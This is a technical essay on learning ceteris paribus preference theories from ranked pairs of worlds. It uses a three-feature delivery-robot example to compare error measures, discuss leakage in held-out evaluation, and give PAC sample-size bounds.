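# Learning a preference theory from ranked pairs of complete world descriptions

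## What the learner is given and what it must return

A preference theory is a set of general rules about which outcomes somebody prefers. A program learns one from pairs of outcomes, each pair marked with the better of the two. It must return rules that reproduce those marks and also rank pairs it has never seen. For example, the owner of a delivery robot might care that nobody is hurt, that the parcel is on time and that the parcel is intact. The owner can say which of two complete outcomes is better, but the robot needs more general rules, such as that an outcome in which nobody is hurt is better than one in which somebody is, all else being equal.

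Researchers studied rules of this kind before they studied how to learn them. Planning programs in artificial intelligence worked towards goals, which a final state either met or failed, so a program had no basis for choosing between two plans that both met the goal. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, proposed defining a goal as a condition that the agent prefers having to not having when everything else stays the same. In the same year, Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991), in *A Logic of Relative Desire*, extended the idea from comparing a condition with its opposite to comparing any two conditions. McGeachie and Doyle (2002), in *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences*, then gave algorithms that turn a set of such rules into a ranking of outcomes and the ranking into numbers. Sachdev (2007), in *On Learning of Ceteris Paribus Preference Theories*, a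 master's thesis that Doyle supervised, studied the reverse problem of learning the rules from the ranking.

The problem is relevant to aligning AI systems with human values because developers commonly train language models on comparisons. A person marks which of two answers is better, and the developers fit a reward model, a network that scores answers, to the marks. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) point out that each comparison records a choice but not the reason for it. Inverse Constitutional AI tries to recover the reasons by inferring written principles from the comparisons. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) proposes also asking people for their reasons, to rely less on a language model's guesses. Even good principles may not settle a decision. Clifford and colleagues applied the same principles in two ways, with a language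 model as judge and by majority vote, and found that the results agreed only 73% of the time. The definition of a preference theory includes how its rules combine, so anyone who has the theory can work out which outcomes it ranks and which it leaves open. However, somebody must first describe every outcome by a fixed list of yes-or-no properties.

### Worlds and ranked pairs

Those yes-or-no properties are the features. The robot has three: f1 (nobody is hurt), f2 (the parcel is on time) and f3 (the parcel is intact). A world, which logicians call a model, is a complete description that gives every feature a value. A string of bits is a compact way to write a world. For example, 101 stands for the world in which nobody is hurt and the parcel arrives late but intact. With N features there are 2^N worlds, so the robot's three features give eight.

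| World | People | Parcel |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | nobody hurt | on time, intact |
| 110 | nobody hurt | on time, broken |
| 101 | nobody hurt | late, intact |
| 100 | nobody hurt | late, broken |
| 011 | somebody hurt | on time, intact |
| 010 | somebody hurt | on time, broken |
| 001 | somebody hurt | late, intact |
| 000 | somebody hurt | late, broken |

Each training example is a ranked pair, which consists of two worlds and the statement that the agent prefers the first to the second, such as 110 ≻ 010. Three binary features give eight worlds and 28 pairs, which one person could rank in an afternoon. Ten features give 523,776 pairs, and twenty give about 550 billion. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (1999), in *Reasoning With Conditional Ceteris Paribus Preference Statements*, call directly comparing all pairs generally infeasible, partly because there are so many and partly because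 two complete outcomes are hard for anyone to compare. These difficulties are the reason for the interest in general rules.

### What a single rule ranks

A preference rule has the form p ≻ q, where p and q are conditions built from features with "and" (∧) and "not" (¬). Reading the rule as "every world with p is at least as good as every world with q" fails once there are two goals. Suppose the owner wants nobody hurt and also wants the parcel on time. By the first goal, 101 is at least as good as 011. By the second, 011 is at least as good as 101. The owner must then be indifferent between a late parcel with nobody hurt and a punctual parcel with an injury. Doyle and colleagues proved that, with any number of independent goals, this reading leaves only three grades of outcome, depending on whether a world meets all, some or none of the goals.

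The clause "all else being equal" (ceteris paribus) fixes this. On this reading, p ≻ q ranks one world above another if the first has p and not q, the second has q and not p, and the two agree on every feature that the rule does not mention. *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives* (Doyle and Wellman, 1994) gives a good reason for the "and not" conditions. If both worlds have p, they can differ only in whether they have q, so comparing them no longer compares p with q.

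It helps to draw the worlds as points, with an arrow from the better world to the worse for every ranking. The rule f1 ≻ ¬f1 (nobody hurt over somebody hurt) then yields four arrows:

- 111 → 011
- 110 → 010
- 101 → 001
- 100 → 000

In each ranked pair, the parcel's outcome is the same in both worlds. The rule does not rank 100 against 011, because those two worlds also differ in what happens to the parcel. With N features, a rule of this simple form always yields 2^(N−1) arrows, so one short rule over twenty features represents 524,288 rankings.

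The rule f1 ≻ f2∧f3 puts nobody being hurt above a flawless delivery. The worlds with f1 but without the flawless delivery are 100, 101 and 110, and only 011 has the flawless delivery without f1. Because the rule mentions all three features, there are no others to hold equal, and it ranks each of 100, 101 and 110 above 011. The other 25 of the 28 pairs remain open, including every pair that contains the best world, 111, because 111 satisfies both sides of the rule.

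Sachdev's thesis defines strict preference inconsistently. It first requires only that, in each context, some world on the p side beat some world on the q side, but shortly afterwards it lets a rule entail every matching pair. The two definitions agree for f1 ≻ ¬f1, because each context holds just one world per side. They differ for f1 ≻ f2∧f3, where the first requires only one of the three worlds, say 110, to beat 011 outright. The condition in the original logic was weaker still. Doyle and colleagues required that no matching pair go the wrong way and that at least one be strict, and McGeachie (2002), in *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences*, a thesis with the same title as the later joint paper, writes out the quantifiers to that effect. On that definition, the owner could hold f1 ≻ ¬f1 and still not care about an injury in the world where the parcel is late and broken anyway.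 From here on, a rule entails every matching pair.

Some natural-looking rules yield no arrows. To express "safe and punctual is better than just safe", an owner has to write f1∧f2 ≻ f1∧¬f2. The shorter rule f1∧f2 ≻ f1 yields no arrows because no world has f1∧f2 while lacking f1.

That last rule is a conditional one, in which on time beats late given that nobody is hurt. Conditional rules have the form t → (p ≻ q). An owner might think that the robot should be late if somebody is hurt, because a punctual robot cannot have stopped to help. This is written ¬f1 → (¬f2 ≻ f2). Sachdev turns it into an ordinary rule by adding the condition to both sides, which gives ¬f1∧¬f2 ≻ ¬f1∧f2. This rule yields two arrows, 000 → 010 and 001 → 011.

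Sachdev, like McGeachie before him, allows this rewriting whenever t shares no features with p or q, which is too permissive. If the condition is "the parcel is on time or intact" and the preference is f1 ≻ ¬f1, the conditional rule compares only worlds that agree on the other two features. It gives three arrows, 111 → 011, 110 → 010 and 101 → 001. The rewritten rule mentions all three features, so it holds none of them equal and gives nine arrows, ranking each of 111, 110 and 101 above each of 011, 010 and 001. (Sachdev's language has no "or", but one can be built from "and" and "not".) The 1991 logic already contained a similar counterexample. The rewriting is safe if t is a plain conjunction, such as f2∧¬f3, as it is in all the conditional rules below.

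### From rules to a theory

A preference theory is a set of rules together with every ranking that follows from them by transitivity (if a is preferred to b and b to c, then a is preferred to c). Its preference graph has a point for each world and an arrow for each ranking the theory entails. For example, the rule f1 ≻ ¬f1 gives 111 → 011 and the rule f2 ≻ ¬f2 gives 011 → 001, so a theory with both rules also contains 111 → 001. Neither rule gives that arrow alone, because the two worlds differ in two features. Two rankings from the same rule never chain, because no world can be on both the preferred and the less preferred side of a rule.

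Suppose the owner lists the three obvious goals, f1 ≻ ¬f1, f2 ≻ ¬f2 and f3 ≻ ¬f3. A theory of goals alone ranks one world above another exactly when the first meets every goal that the second meets, and at least one more. This orders 19 of the 28 pairs, but leaves others open, including 100 against 011. An owner who has named safety, punctuality and care of the parcel as goals has therefore not yet told the robot that a safe failure is better than an otherwise perfect delivery that injures somebody. Wellman and Doyle made the general point in 1991 that goals alone do not determine a choice, and that the agent must also specify how strongly it prefers one goal to another.

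The fourth rule, f1 ≻ f2∧f3, ranks three more pairs directly and another four by chaining (100 beats 011 and 011 beats 010, so 100 beats 010). The theory now ranks 26 of the 28 pairs. It leaves 110 against 101 and 010 against 001 unranked, and both depend on whether a broken parcel that arrives on time is better than an intact one that arrives late.

Two unranked worlds are not necessarily tied, because indifference is itself a judgement that each world is at least as good as the other, and the four rules contain no such judgement. The owner may have a firm view about broken and late parcels that no rule has captured yet, or may have no view at all, and the theory does not distinguish the two cases.

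A theory can also be inconsistent, which means that it ranks some pair of worlds both ways. This happens if the owner adds the rule about stopping to help, ¬f1 → (¬f2 ≻ f2), to the four above. The new rule gives 000 → 010, while f2 ≻ ¬f2 gives 010 → 000. People often write a general rule with an exception and expect the exception to override it, but these rules have no priorities, so both apply in full. To remove the contradiction, the owner has to narrow the general rule to f1 → (f2 ≻ ¬f2).

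Other contradictions are harder to spot because they involve more than two rules. Any two of the rules f1 ≻ f2, f2 ≻ f3 and f3 ≻ f1 are compatible, but together the three produce a cycle, with arrows from 100 to 010, from 010 to 001 and from 001 back to 100. A program therefore has to look for cycles in the graph, since comparing rules two at a time would miss this. Here "consistent" means only that the theory never ranks two worlds both ways. Machine-learning authors also use the word for a learner that gets all its training examples right.

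The exception about helping also shows how much the choice of features matters. Wellman and Doyle discuss a person who likes wearing a raincoat in the rain and dislikes it otherwise. Wearing a raincoat is then not a goal, but being dry might be, and adding "dry" to the list of features could remove the reversal. Similarly, the robot's owner wants the injured person to get help after an accident, and lateness is only a sign that help was given. With a fourth feature for whether help was given, being on time could go back to being a plain goal.

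### Why not a list, or a score?

The simplest record of somebody's preferences is a list of ranked pairs. Any such list can be turned into a theory by writing each pair as a rule so specific that it yields only one arrow. For example, 110 ≻ 010 becomes f1∧f2∧¬f3 ≻ ¬f1∧f2∧¬f3. Such a theory ranks no new pairs except those that follow by transitivity. Sachdev therefore wants theories that are small and free of redundancy, where a theory is redundant if some rule can be removed without changing the graph. By that standard, the robot's four-rule theory is redundant, because f1 ≻ ¬f1 can be removed. The other three rules already give the chains 111 → 101 → 011, 110 → 011 → 010, 101 → 011 → 001 and 100 → 011 → 001 → 000, which supply all four of its arrows by transitivity. A learner looking for a small theory may well leave out this rule, even though the owner would surely state it first.

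A utility function gives every world a number, with higher numbers for better worlds. This makes worlds easier to compare, because a program only has to compare two numbers, whereas with a theory it has to search for a chain of arrows from one world to the other. But a number is always higher than, lower than or equal to another, so a utility function can't leave a pair open. Anyone who builds one from a theory therefore has to decide how to order the pairs that the theory leaves open, or whether to treat them as equal.

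McGeachie and Doyle describe four ways of doing this, and two of them show how much room there is. Take the theory whose only rule is f1 ≻ f2∧f3. Their "minimizing" function scores a world by the longest chain of arrows leading down from it. The worlds 100, 101 and 110 get 1 and all others get 0, including 111, so a run in which everything goes right scores below one in which the parcel comes late and broken. Their "maximizing" function starts every world at the length of the longest chain in the graph and subtracts the longest chain leading down to it. Now 011 gets 0 and everything else gets 1, which puts 000, the world where everything goes wrong, level with 111. Both functions respect the rule perfectly on the three pairs it ranks. They disagree only where the rule gives no guidance, and there the numbers come from the method of construction and not from the owner. (The sizes of the numbers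 mean nothing either; only their order does.)

### Learning as a search

Sachdev assumes that the owner's answers reflect a consistent theory T, which has a preference graph. The learner receives some of the arrows in that graph as ranked pairs, gathered by watching the agent's choices or by asking. It must return a theory T′, written in the same language of rules, whose graph matches that of T as closely as possible. A theory can be treated as a function that takes two worlds in order and returns 1 if there is an arrow from the first to the second and 0 otherwise. Each ranked pair then gives two values of this function. For example, the pair 110 → 010 gives 1 for (110, 010) and 0 for (010, 110).

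A third kind of fact, that the true theory leaves a pair unranked, never appears in such data because every training pair is ranked. If the owner has no preference between 110 and 101 but the learner returns f2 ≻ f3, which ranks 110 above 101, no training example will contradict that ranking.

Sachdev treats learning as search, an idea taken from machine learning. The set of theories that the learner may return is its hypothesis space, and learning means searching that space for a theory that agrees with the examples. The choice of space matters even with a single example, because at least four rules reproduce the pair 110 ≻ 010, whose two worlds differ only in f1.

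| Rule | Arrows it entails |
|---|---|
| f1 ≻ ¬f1 | 111 → 011, 110 → 010, 101 → 001, 100 → 000 |
| f2 → (f1 ≻ ¬f1) | 111 → 011, 110 → 010 |
| ¬f3 → (f1 ≻ ¬f1) | 110 → 010, 100 → 000 |
| f2∧¬f3 → (f1 ≻ ¬f1) | 110 → 010 |

All four fit the example equally well, and they differ about everything else. A second example, 101 ≻ 001, agrees with only the first of them, but a theory made of two narrow rules, one for each example, fits just as well. If the hypothesis space contains every possible theory, some version of the bare list will always fit, and the examples determine the ranking of an unseen pair only when it follows by transitivity. If the space contains only unconditional rules about single features, comparing 110 with 010 is enough to single out f1 ≻ ¬f1, which implies three rankings that the owner never gave. Restrictions such as the CP-net lie between these extremes. A CP-net gives each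 feature a table of preferred values that may depend on a few other features. A learner with a narrow space needs fewer answers from the owner, but it will be wrong about an owner whose preferences fall outside that space.

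## Measuring accuracy and training error

A learned theory can omit or reverse rankings the owner holds, or add rankings the owner does not hold. Which of two theories counts as better can depend on how heavily the error measure weighs each fault. The measure also needs a denominator, and Sachdev's thesis uses two different denominators for what it calls "true error".

### Three definitions of error

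Let T be the true theory and T′ the learned one, and let E(T) and E(T′) be the sets of arrows in their preference graphs.

The training error is the share of training pairs that the learned theory gets wrong:

training error = (training pairs whose arrow is missing from E(T′)) / (all training pairs)

The formula above counts pairs, and a pair is wrong if T′ reverses it or leaves its worlds unranked. Sachdev takes two examples from each ranked pair, one for each order of its worlds. The empty theory, which has no rules and no arrows, gets half of these examples right, so its training error is 50% when counting examples and 100% when counting pairs.

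The graph error, equation 4.1 in the thesis, compares the two graphs arrow by arrow:

graph error = |E(T′) △ E(T)| / |E(T)|

The symbol △ stands for the arrows that are in one graph but not in the other.

The distribution error comes from the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in which a learner must, with high probability, return a hypothesis whose error is small. If D is a probability distribution over ordered pairs of worlds, then

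distribution error = the probability that T(m, m′) ≠ T′(m, m′) for a pair (m, m′) drawn from D

where T(m, m′) is 1 if the theory has an arrow from m to m′ and 0 otherwise.

Sachdev remarks that under a uniform distribution this last error reduces to the one "defined earlier". That is true of the general definition in his introduction to machine learning, where error is the share of all instances that the learner misclassifies. It is not true of equation 4.1. To see the difference, let r be the number of pairs that T′ reverses, s the number that T ranks and T′ leaves open, and x the number that T leaves open and T′ ranks. A reversed pair accounts for two differing arrows, because the right one is absent and a wrong one is present. Then

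graph error = (2r + s + x) / |E(T)|

uniform distribution error = (2r + s + x) / (2^N × (2^N − 1))

The graph error and the uniform distribution error have the same numerator. The denominator is the number of true arrows for the graph error and the number of ordered pairs of different worlds for the uniform distribution error. The second denominator is always at least twice as large as the first, and usually far larger.

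Sachdev also describes an instance as an edge of the preference graph. If D covered only the true arrows, the denominators would match, but extra arrows would not count in the numerator. The two errors would then agree only for a learned theory that neither reverses nor adds any arrows.

### A worked example

Suppose the robot's owner cares only that nobody is hurt, so the true theory is {f1 ≻ ¬f1}. It has 4 arrows among the 56 ordered pairs of the eight worlds. The table compares it with three other theories: the empty theory, the reversed theory {¬f1 ≻ f1}, and a theory with the rules f3 ≻ ¬f3, f2 ≻ f3 and f1 ≻ f2∧f3. The last theory ranks every pair, in the order 111, 110, 101, 100, 011, 010, 001, 000. This total order keeps all four true arrows and adds 24.

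| Learned theory | Reversed (r) | Left open (s) | Extra (x) | Graph error | Uniform distribution error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True theory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty theory | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4/56 (7%) |
| Reversed theory | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8/56 (14%) |
| Total order | 0 | 0 | 24 | 6 | 24/56 (43%) |

When the truth is fixed, both measures always put the theories in the same order, but their sizes mean different things. The empty theory has learned nothing, yet its distribution error is only 7%. The gap between the two measures widens with the number of features. With twenty features, the rule f1 ≻ ¬f1 has 524,288 arrows among about 1.1 trillion ordered pairs, so the empty theory has a uniform distribution error of about 0.00005%, while its graph error is still 1.

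This matters because the sample-size bounds in the next section limit the distribution error. In the twenty-feature case, a theory with a uniform distribution error of 1% could have a graph error of more than 20,000. The empty theory would meet the 1% target without any data.

The graph error is undefined if the owner has no preferences, and its maximum depends on the owner. With three features, a consistent theory can reach a graph error of 8 against an owner whose only rule is f1 ≻ ¬f1, but only 2 against an owner who ranks all 28 pairs. Averaging graph errors over several owners therefore gives the most weight to those with the fewest preferences.

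### When an extra ranking is a mistake

The total order has a higher graph error than the reversed theory, even though it would lead a robot to better choices. Whenever the owner had a preference between two outcomes, a robot using the total order would pick the one without an injury, while a robot using the reversed theory would pick the one with an injury. The total order's error is higher because graph error adds 2 for each reversed pair and 1 for each extra ranking, and the total order has six times as many extra rankings as the reversed theory has reversed pairs. The total order would have the lower error only if a reversed pair counted more than six times as much as an extra ranking.

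Whether the extra rankings should count as errors depends on why the owner's theory leaves those pairs unranked. If the owner does not care whether the parcel arrives late and intact or on time and broken, an extra ranking does no harm when neither outcome takes more resources than the other. It does harm when the robot can use resources to get the outcome it ranks higher, since it might use up its battery to deliver the parcel on time but broken, which the owner values no more than a late, intact delivery. If the owner cannot compare the two outcomes and would want the robot to ask, the extra ranking is a mistake even when both take the same resources, because the robot will not ask. If the owner has a view that nobody has recorded yet, the extra ranking is a guess that may be right, and the only way to find out is to ask the owner another question.

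The graph gives a limited clue to which case applies. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) calls two outcomes strongly incomparable if they lie in separate components of the graph, so that no path joins them even if one ignores the direction of the arrows. The paper attributes this to missing information about some features. Outcomes are weakly incomparable if they lie in the same component but no directed path leads from one to the other. The graph of f1 ≻ ¬f1 has four components of two worlds each, so all 24 open pairs are strongly incomparable. This fits the paper's explanation, since the theory has no rule about the parcel. With the three goals f1, f2 and f3, the graph is connected, so its nine open pairs are all weakly incomparable. Both kinds of incomparability can reflect either indifference or an unrecorded view, so it is still necessary to ask.

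### Charging for silence

The Kendall distance between two complete rankings is the number of pairs that they order in opposite ways. Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues (2018), in *CPMetric*, use a version for CP-nets, which may leave pairs open. It charges 1 for a pair that the two CP-nets order in opposite ways and a penalty p for a pair that only one of them orders, where p is at least 0.5 and less than 1. In the notation above, the distance is r + p(s + x). At p = 0.5, this is exactly half the numerator of the graph error, so Sachdev's measure is a Kendall distance with a different denominator. (Loreggia and colleagues divide by the number of outcomes, which they say brings the distance into the range from 0 to 1. It does not, because two opposite orders of eight worlds disagree on 28 pairs, and 28/8 is 3.5. Dividing by the number of pairs would work.)

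The total order would beat the reversed theory only if 24p were less than 4, which requires p to be below 1/6. A penalty that low violates the triangle inequality, which requires that the route through a third theory is never shorter than the direct route. The true and reversed theories are 4 apart, but the route through the empty theory has length 4p + 4p, which is less than 4 for any p below 0.5. *Kendall Tau Sequence Distance* (2019) reports the same threshold for rankings with ties, where the penalised distance is a metric if p lies between 0.5 and 1.

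Grouping many owners by how similar their preferences are may require that property, but scoring one learned theory against one true theory does not. The scorer can then set separate penalties for a missing ranking and an extra one.

Methods for ties need care when applied to open pairs, because openness is not always transitive. If a ties with b and b ties with c, then a ties with c. Under the three goals, however, 100 against 011 is open and so is 011 against 101, but 101 beats 100.

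### Rank correlation and pairwise accuracy

Many evaluations use Kendall's tau, which turns the count of disagreements into a correlation. Cheng, Rademaker and colleagues, in *Predicting Partial Orders*, give the formula for two complete rankings of k items:

τ = (c − d) / (k(k − 1)/2)

Here c is the number of pairs that the two rankings order the same way, and d is the number they order in opposite ways. The result ranges from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one.

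The formula scores even a perfect copy of the true theory too low when that theory leaves pairs open. Eight worlds form 28 pairs, so a perfect copy of {f1 ≻ ¬f1}, which ranks only 4 of them, scores 4/28, or 0.14. Dividing instead by the number of pairs that the true theory ranks gives the true theory a score of 1, the empty theory 0 and the reversed theory −1. But the total order also scores 1, because the 24 pairs it should have left open are no longer counted.

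Pairwise accuracy, which developers use to test reward models, has the same blind spot when every test pair has a winner. It also gives 0% to both the empty and the reversed theory if abstaining counts as an error. If the evaluator instead scores only the pairs that the learner ranks, the learner can avoid every mistake by abstaining on every pair, as Cheng and colleagues point out. They therefore measure completeness as well as correctness. Here the evaluator also needs to measure the share of truly open pairs that the learner ranks, which is 0 out of 24 for the true theory and 24 out of 24 for the total order.

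Other ways of comparing partial orders fail on the same small example. *Partial order similarity based on mutual information* (2016) describes completing each partial order into a total order without contradicting it, then measuring the distance between the two total orders. If the evaluator picks the closest completions, both the empty theory and the total order are at distance 0 from the truth. The paper also mentions a measure that treats two partial orders as equivalent if their diagrams have the same shape, which makes "nobody hurt is better" and "somebody hurt is better" the same theory.

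### Choosing which pairs to score

Before choosing a formula, the evaluator must decide whether to score only the arrows that rules give directly or also those that follow by transitivity. Sachdev includes the implied arrows, reasoning that an agent who answers questions consistently would give those rankings too. Another reason to include them is that direct scoring depends on how the theory is written. The robot's four-rule theory from the previous section has 15 direct arrows. Removing its redundant rule, f1 ≻ ¬f1, removes four of them but leaves the full graph unchanged, so direct scoring would give an error of 27% between two theories that agree on every pair.

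Scoring implied arrows makes some mistakes look larger. If the true theory is the three goals and the learner misses f3 ≻ ¬f3, it loses 4 of 12 direct arrows (33%), but 9 of 19 once implied arrows count (47%). The higher error rate is reasonable for a robot that will have to compare all kinds of pairs. The direct count is easier to read when checking which rule a learner missed.

How accurate a theory appears can depend on the distribution of test pairs. Uniform sampling mostly produces pairs of worlds that differ in about half their features, but a person answering questions, or a robot choosing between two routes, may face pairs that differ in only one or two. With twenty features, only about one uniformly drawn pair in 52,000 is a swap, a pair that differs in exactly one feature. The next table shows how the three wrong theories from the worked example score on three distributions.

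| Ordered pairs drawn uniformly from | Empty theory | Reversed theory | Total order |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 pairs | 7% | 14% | 43% |
| The 24 swaps | 17% | 33% | 33% |
| The 4 true arrows | 100% | 100% | 0% |

On swaps, the reversed theory and the total order tie. On the true arrows, the total order is perfect.

Test pairs also differ in difficulty. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) analyses learners that give each item a numerical score, and finds that pairs with a larger gap between their true scores are easier to rank correctly, even if the estimated scores are moderately wrong. An evaluator who tests mostly pairs with large gaps will therefore measure a higher accuracy for the same learner. A preference theory has no score gaps to measure, so the evaluator would have to ask the owner which comparisons were close.

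Finally, some mistakes matter more than others. Hüllermeier and Słowiński (2024), in *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding*, note that the Kendall distance penalises a mistake at the bottom of a ranking as much as one at the top, although in many applications the top matters more. Kumar and Vassilvitskii, in *Generalized Distances between Rankings*, add weights for positions and for individual items. For the robot, position is a poor guide to how much a mistake matters. Reversing 100 and 000 is a mistake near the bottom of the order, but it means preferring an injury. It makes more sense to weight each pair by how much the owner would mind the wrong choice, but the owner has to supply those weights, because a ranked pair shows only which world is preferred, not how strongly. A later section covers how a mistaken ranking affects the robot's actions.

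### Why zero training error proves little

A learner can always reach zero training error on consistent data by memorising it. It writes one fully specific rule for each training pair, like the bare list in the previous section. This memorising theory is consistent as long as the training pairs contain no cycle. (If they do contain one, no consistent theory can fit them all.)

Suppose the truth is again f1 ≻ ¬f1 and the learner is trained on two of the four true arrows. The memorising theory has a training error of 0 and a graph error of 1/2. With twenty features and 1,000 different training pairs, its training error is still 0, but it contains only 0.2% of the true arrows, so its graph error is 0.998.

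A theory can also fit the data and still be wrong because it ranks too many pairs. Even if the learner sees all four arrows of the three-feature example, 2,520 different total orders are consistent with them and so have zero training error. Some of these orders rank a flawless delivery first, while others rank it sixth.

Sachdev notes that a learner with no training error can still have a true error above zero. The general reason, according to Hüllermeier and Słowiński, is that a hypothesis space flexible enough to fit any training data normally leads to overfitting. Zero training error is stronger evidence when the learner could easily have failed to achieve it. Fitting 1,000 varied pairs with one unconditional rule is good evidence for that rule, but fitting them with 1,000 rules gives no evidence about other pairs.

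### Held-out pairs and leakage

The usual way to measure accuracy is to hold out some ranked pairs, train the learner on the rest and score it on the held-out pairs. This score estimates the error on the distribution the pairs came from. But if every held-out pair has a winner, the score cannot detect whether the learner also ranks pairs that the owner does not. Testing for this requires some questions to which the owner can answer "neither".

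A held-out test also fails if information about the test pairs reaches the learner during training. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) calls this test-to-train leakage and lists failing to consider dependent samples as one of the causes. A random split is enough only when the samples are independent, and ranked pairs depend on each other in several ways.

Each ranked pair gives two rows of data, one for each order. If a random split puts one row in the training set and the other in the test set, the learner has effectively seen the answer. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, corrects this kind of mistake in an earlier version of the preprint. Kirin trained small classifiers on a language model's internal states to pick out which of two replies a person had preferred. The first version reported 84.5% accuracy for a linear classifier,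 but its test rows came from the same pairs as its training rows. After Kirin split the data by pair and corrected other faults, the accuracy was 61.5%.

A larger classifier's accuracy in the same study fell from 95.2% to 64.7%, for a different reason. The original test always showed the preferred reply first, and the classifier had learned to favour the first position. In a rerun of the original test, accuracy dropped from 94.9% to 19.2% when Kirin swapped the replies. A program that takes two worlds in order and returns a verdict can make this error, but a consistent preference theory cannot, because it never ranks the same pair both ways.

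Transitivity is a less obvious source of leakage. Suppose an owner ranks all eight worlds, and the training set contains the seven pairs of neighbours in that order. The other 21 pairs follow by transitivity, so the memorising theory would score 100% on them without any general rule. In contrast, the pairs ordered by f1 ≻ ¬f1 never chain together, so the memorising theory would get every new pair wrong.

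A simple check is to compare the learner's score on the held-out pairs with the memorising theory's score, which is exactly the share of those pairs that follow from the training pairs by transitivity. If the memorising theory scores 40% and the learner scores 45%, the learner has generalised very little. Getting implied pairs right is useful if such pairs come up in practice, but it does not show that the learner has found the owner's rules.

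In some data sets, chains of comparisons are too rare to matter. *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (2020) describes comparisons from the UT Zappos50k data set in which, for each attribute, nearly 93% of the items appear in only one comparison. No three items are all compared with each other, so the data also cannot show whether people's answers are transitive.

Even without chains, a learner may do better on test pairs whose worlds appeared in training. If 111 wins every training comparison, a program can guess that it will win the next one without having learned the theory behind the preference. Biologists who predict interactions between proteins face the same problem. Park and Marcotte divided test pairs by whether both proteins, one or neither had appeared in training. *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction*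 applies this scheme. *Predicting synthetic lethal interactions using conserved patterns in protein interaction networks* reports Park and Marcotte's finding that models did significantly better in validation when the proteins in the test pairs had also appeared in training.

The strictest split divides the worlds first and forms pairs only within each group. Loreggia and colleagues did this with CP-nets, splitting 1,000 into 900 for training and 100 for testing before pairing them. Since no training pair includes a test world, no test pair can be inferred from the training pairs by transitivity, and the memorising theory scores zero. However, this split leaves many pairs unused. If 20% of the worlds go into the test group, about 32% of all pairs contain one world from each group and must be discarded, and only about 4% are available for testing.

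The training and test sets should sometimes be split by a unit other than the world. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) recommends splitting by whatever unit ties rows together, such as a prompt, a paper or a contest, and never by individual row. If several people supplied the comparisons and the learner must work for new people, the evaluator should hold out all the comparisons from some of the original people. The same study treats a score well above an earlier, cleaner estimate as a sign of leakage. For example, its classifier for newspaper homepages scored 0.86, against an earlier estimate of 0.75.

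### Size and redundancy

Two theories with the same graph have the same error by every measure that includes implied arrows, but one may be much easier to read and check. Sachdev therefore prefers small theories without redundant rules. A theory is minimal if no theory with the same graph has fewer rules.

A minimal theory has no redundant rules, but not every theory without redundant rules is minimal. For example, if the learner is given all four arrows of f1 ≻ ¬f1 and memorises them, it returns four rules. Removing any of these rules would lose an arrow, but the single rule f1 ≻ ¬f1 produces all four arrows.

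Sachdev distinguishes two sources of redundancy. A rule is redundant by overlap if other rules already give each of its arrows directly. For example, f1 ≻ ¬f1 makes f2 → (f1 ≻ ¬f1) redundant. A rule is redundant by transitivity if the other rules give its arrows only through chains. Rules that are redundant by overlap are usually clutter, but one that is redundant by transitivity may be worth keeping for a human reader, since "nobody hurt is better" is easier to check than the three rules that imply it.

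The number of rules is a crude measure, because rules vary in length. Elsewhere in the thesis, Sachdev measures a theory by adding up the number of features in each rule. By that count, the four memorised rules have size 12 and f1 ≻ ¬f1 has size 1. Neither count measures accuracy, since the reversed theory also has size 1 and the total order with 24 unwanted rankings needs only three rules. Size is useful for choosing between theories that do equally well on held-out pairs.

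### Reporting a learner's accuracy

An evaluator can cover these points in a short report:

1. State where the true rankings come from, what an open pair means in them, and how the test pairs were chosen.
2. Split the data by world, person or another natural unit before training, and name the unit.
3. Of the test pairs that the truth ranks, give the numbers that the learner gets right, reverses and leaves open. Of those that the truth leaves open, give the number that the learner ranks.
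4. Give the same numbers for the empty theory and the memorising theory.
5. Show swaps separately from pairs that differ in several features, and mark any pairs whose reversal would be especially serious.
6. If the whole true graph is known, add the graph error together with the number of true arrows and the number of worlds.
7. Give the training error, the number of rules, their total length and whether any are redundant.
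8. Attach a margin of error to the held-out score. With 180 of 200 independent test pairs correct, the 95% interval runs from about 86% to 94%, and it is wider if the same few worlds keep recurring.

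## Choosing the set of theories to search

A wider hypothesis space can fit the preferences of more owners but takes more comparisons to narrow down, so the designer has to balance these effects before the search begins. The number of theories in the space and its VC dimension help show how many comparisons are needed.

### Counting theories

Suppose that a hypothesis space H contains |H| theories and that one of them is true. The learner sees m pairs, drawn independently from a distribution D and correctly labelled, and returns any theory that fits them all. Call a theory bad if its distribution error is above ε. A short argument then shows how many pairs are enough:

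1. A bad theory judges one random pair correctly with probability below 1 − ε.
2. It judges m independent pairs correctly with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. There are at most |H| bad theories, so the chance that any of them fits all m pairs is at most |H|e^(−εm).
4. Requiring this chance to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound.

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

With that many pairs, the learner has a probability of at least 1 − δ of returning a theory with an error of at most ε. The number of pairs needed grows with the logarithm of the number of theories, so at ε = 0.1, doubling the number of theories adds only seven pairs. Halving ε doubles the number of pairs needed.

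Sachdev takes the bound from Haussler's 1988 work and applies it to two extreme cases. In one, the owner's theory is a single rule p ≻ q. With ten features, each feature can appear in p as it is, appear negated or be absent, which gives 3^10 possible conditions. The same holds for q, so there are 3^20 possible rules, or about 3.5 billion. The natural logarithm of that number is about 22. If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so about (22 + 3)/0.1 = 250 pairs are enough.

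If the theory may contain any set of these rules, there are 2^(3^20) theories, and the bound rises to about 2.4 × 10^10 pairs. But ten features give only 1,047,552 ordered pairs of different worlds. The bound gives a sufficient number of pairs, and fewer might be enough, so it can't support Sachdev's conclusion that it exhibits the "inherent complexity" of the problem.

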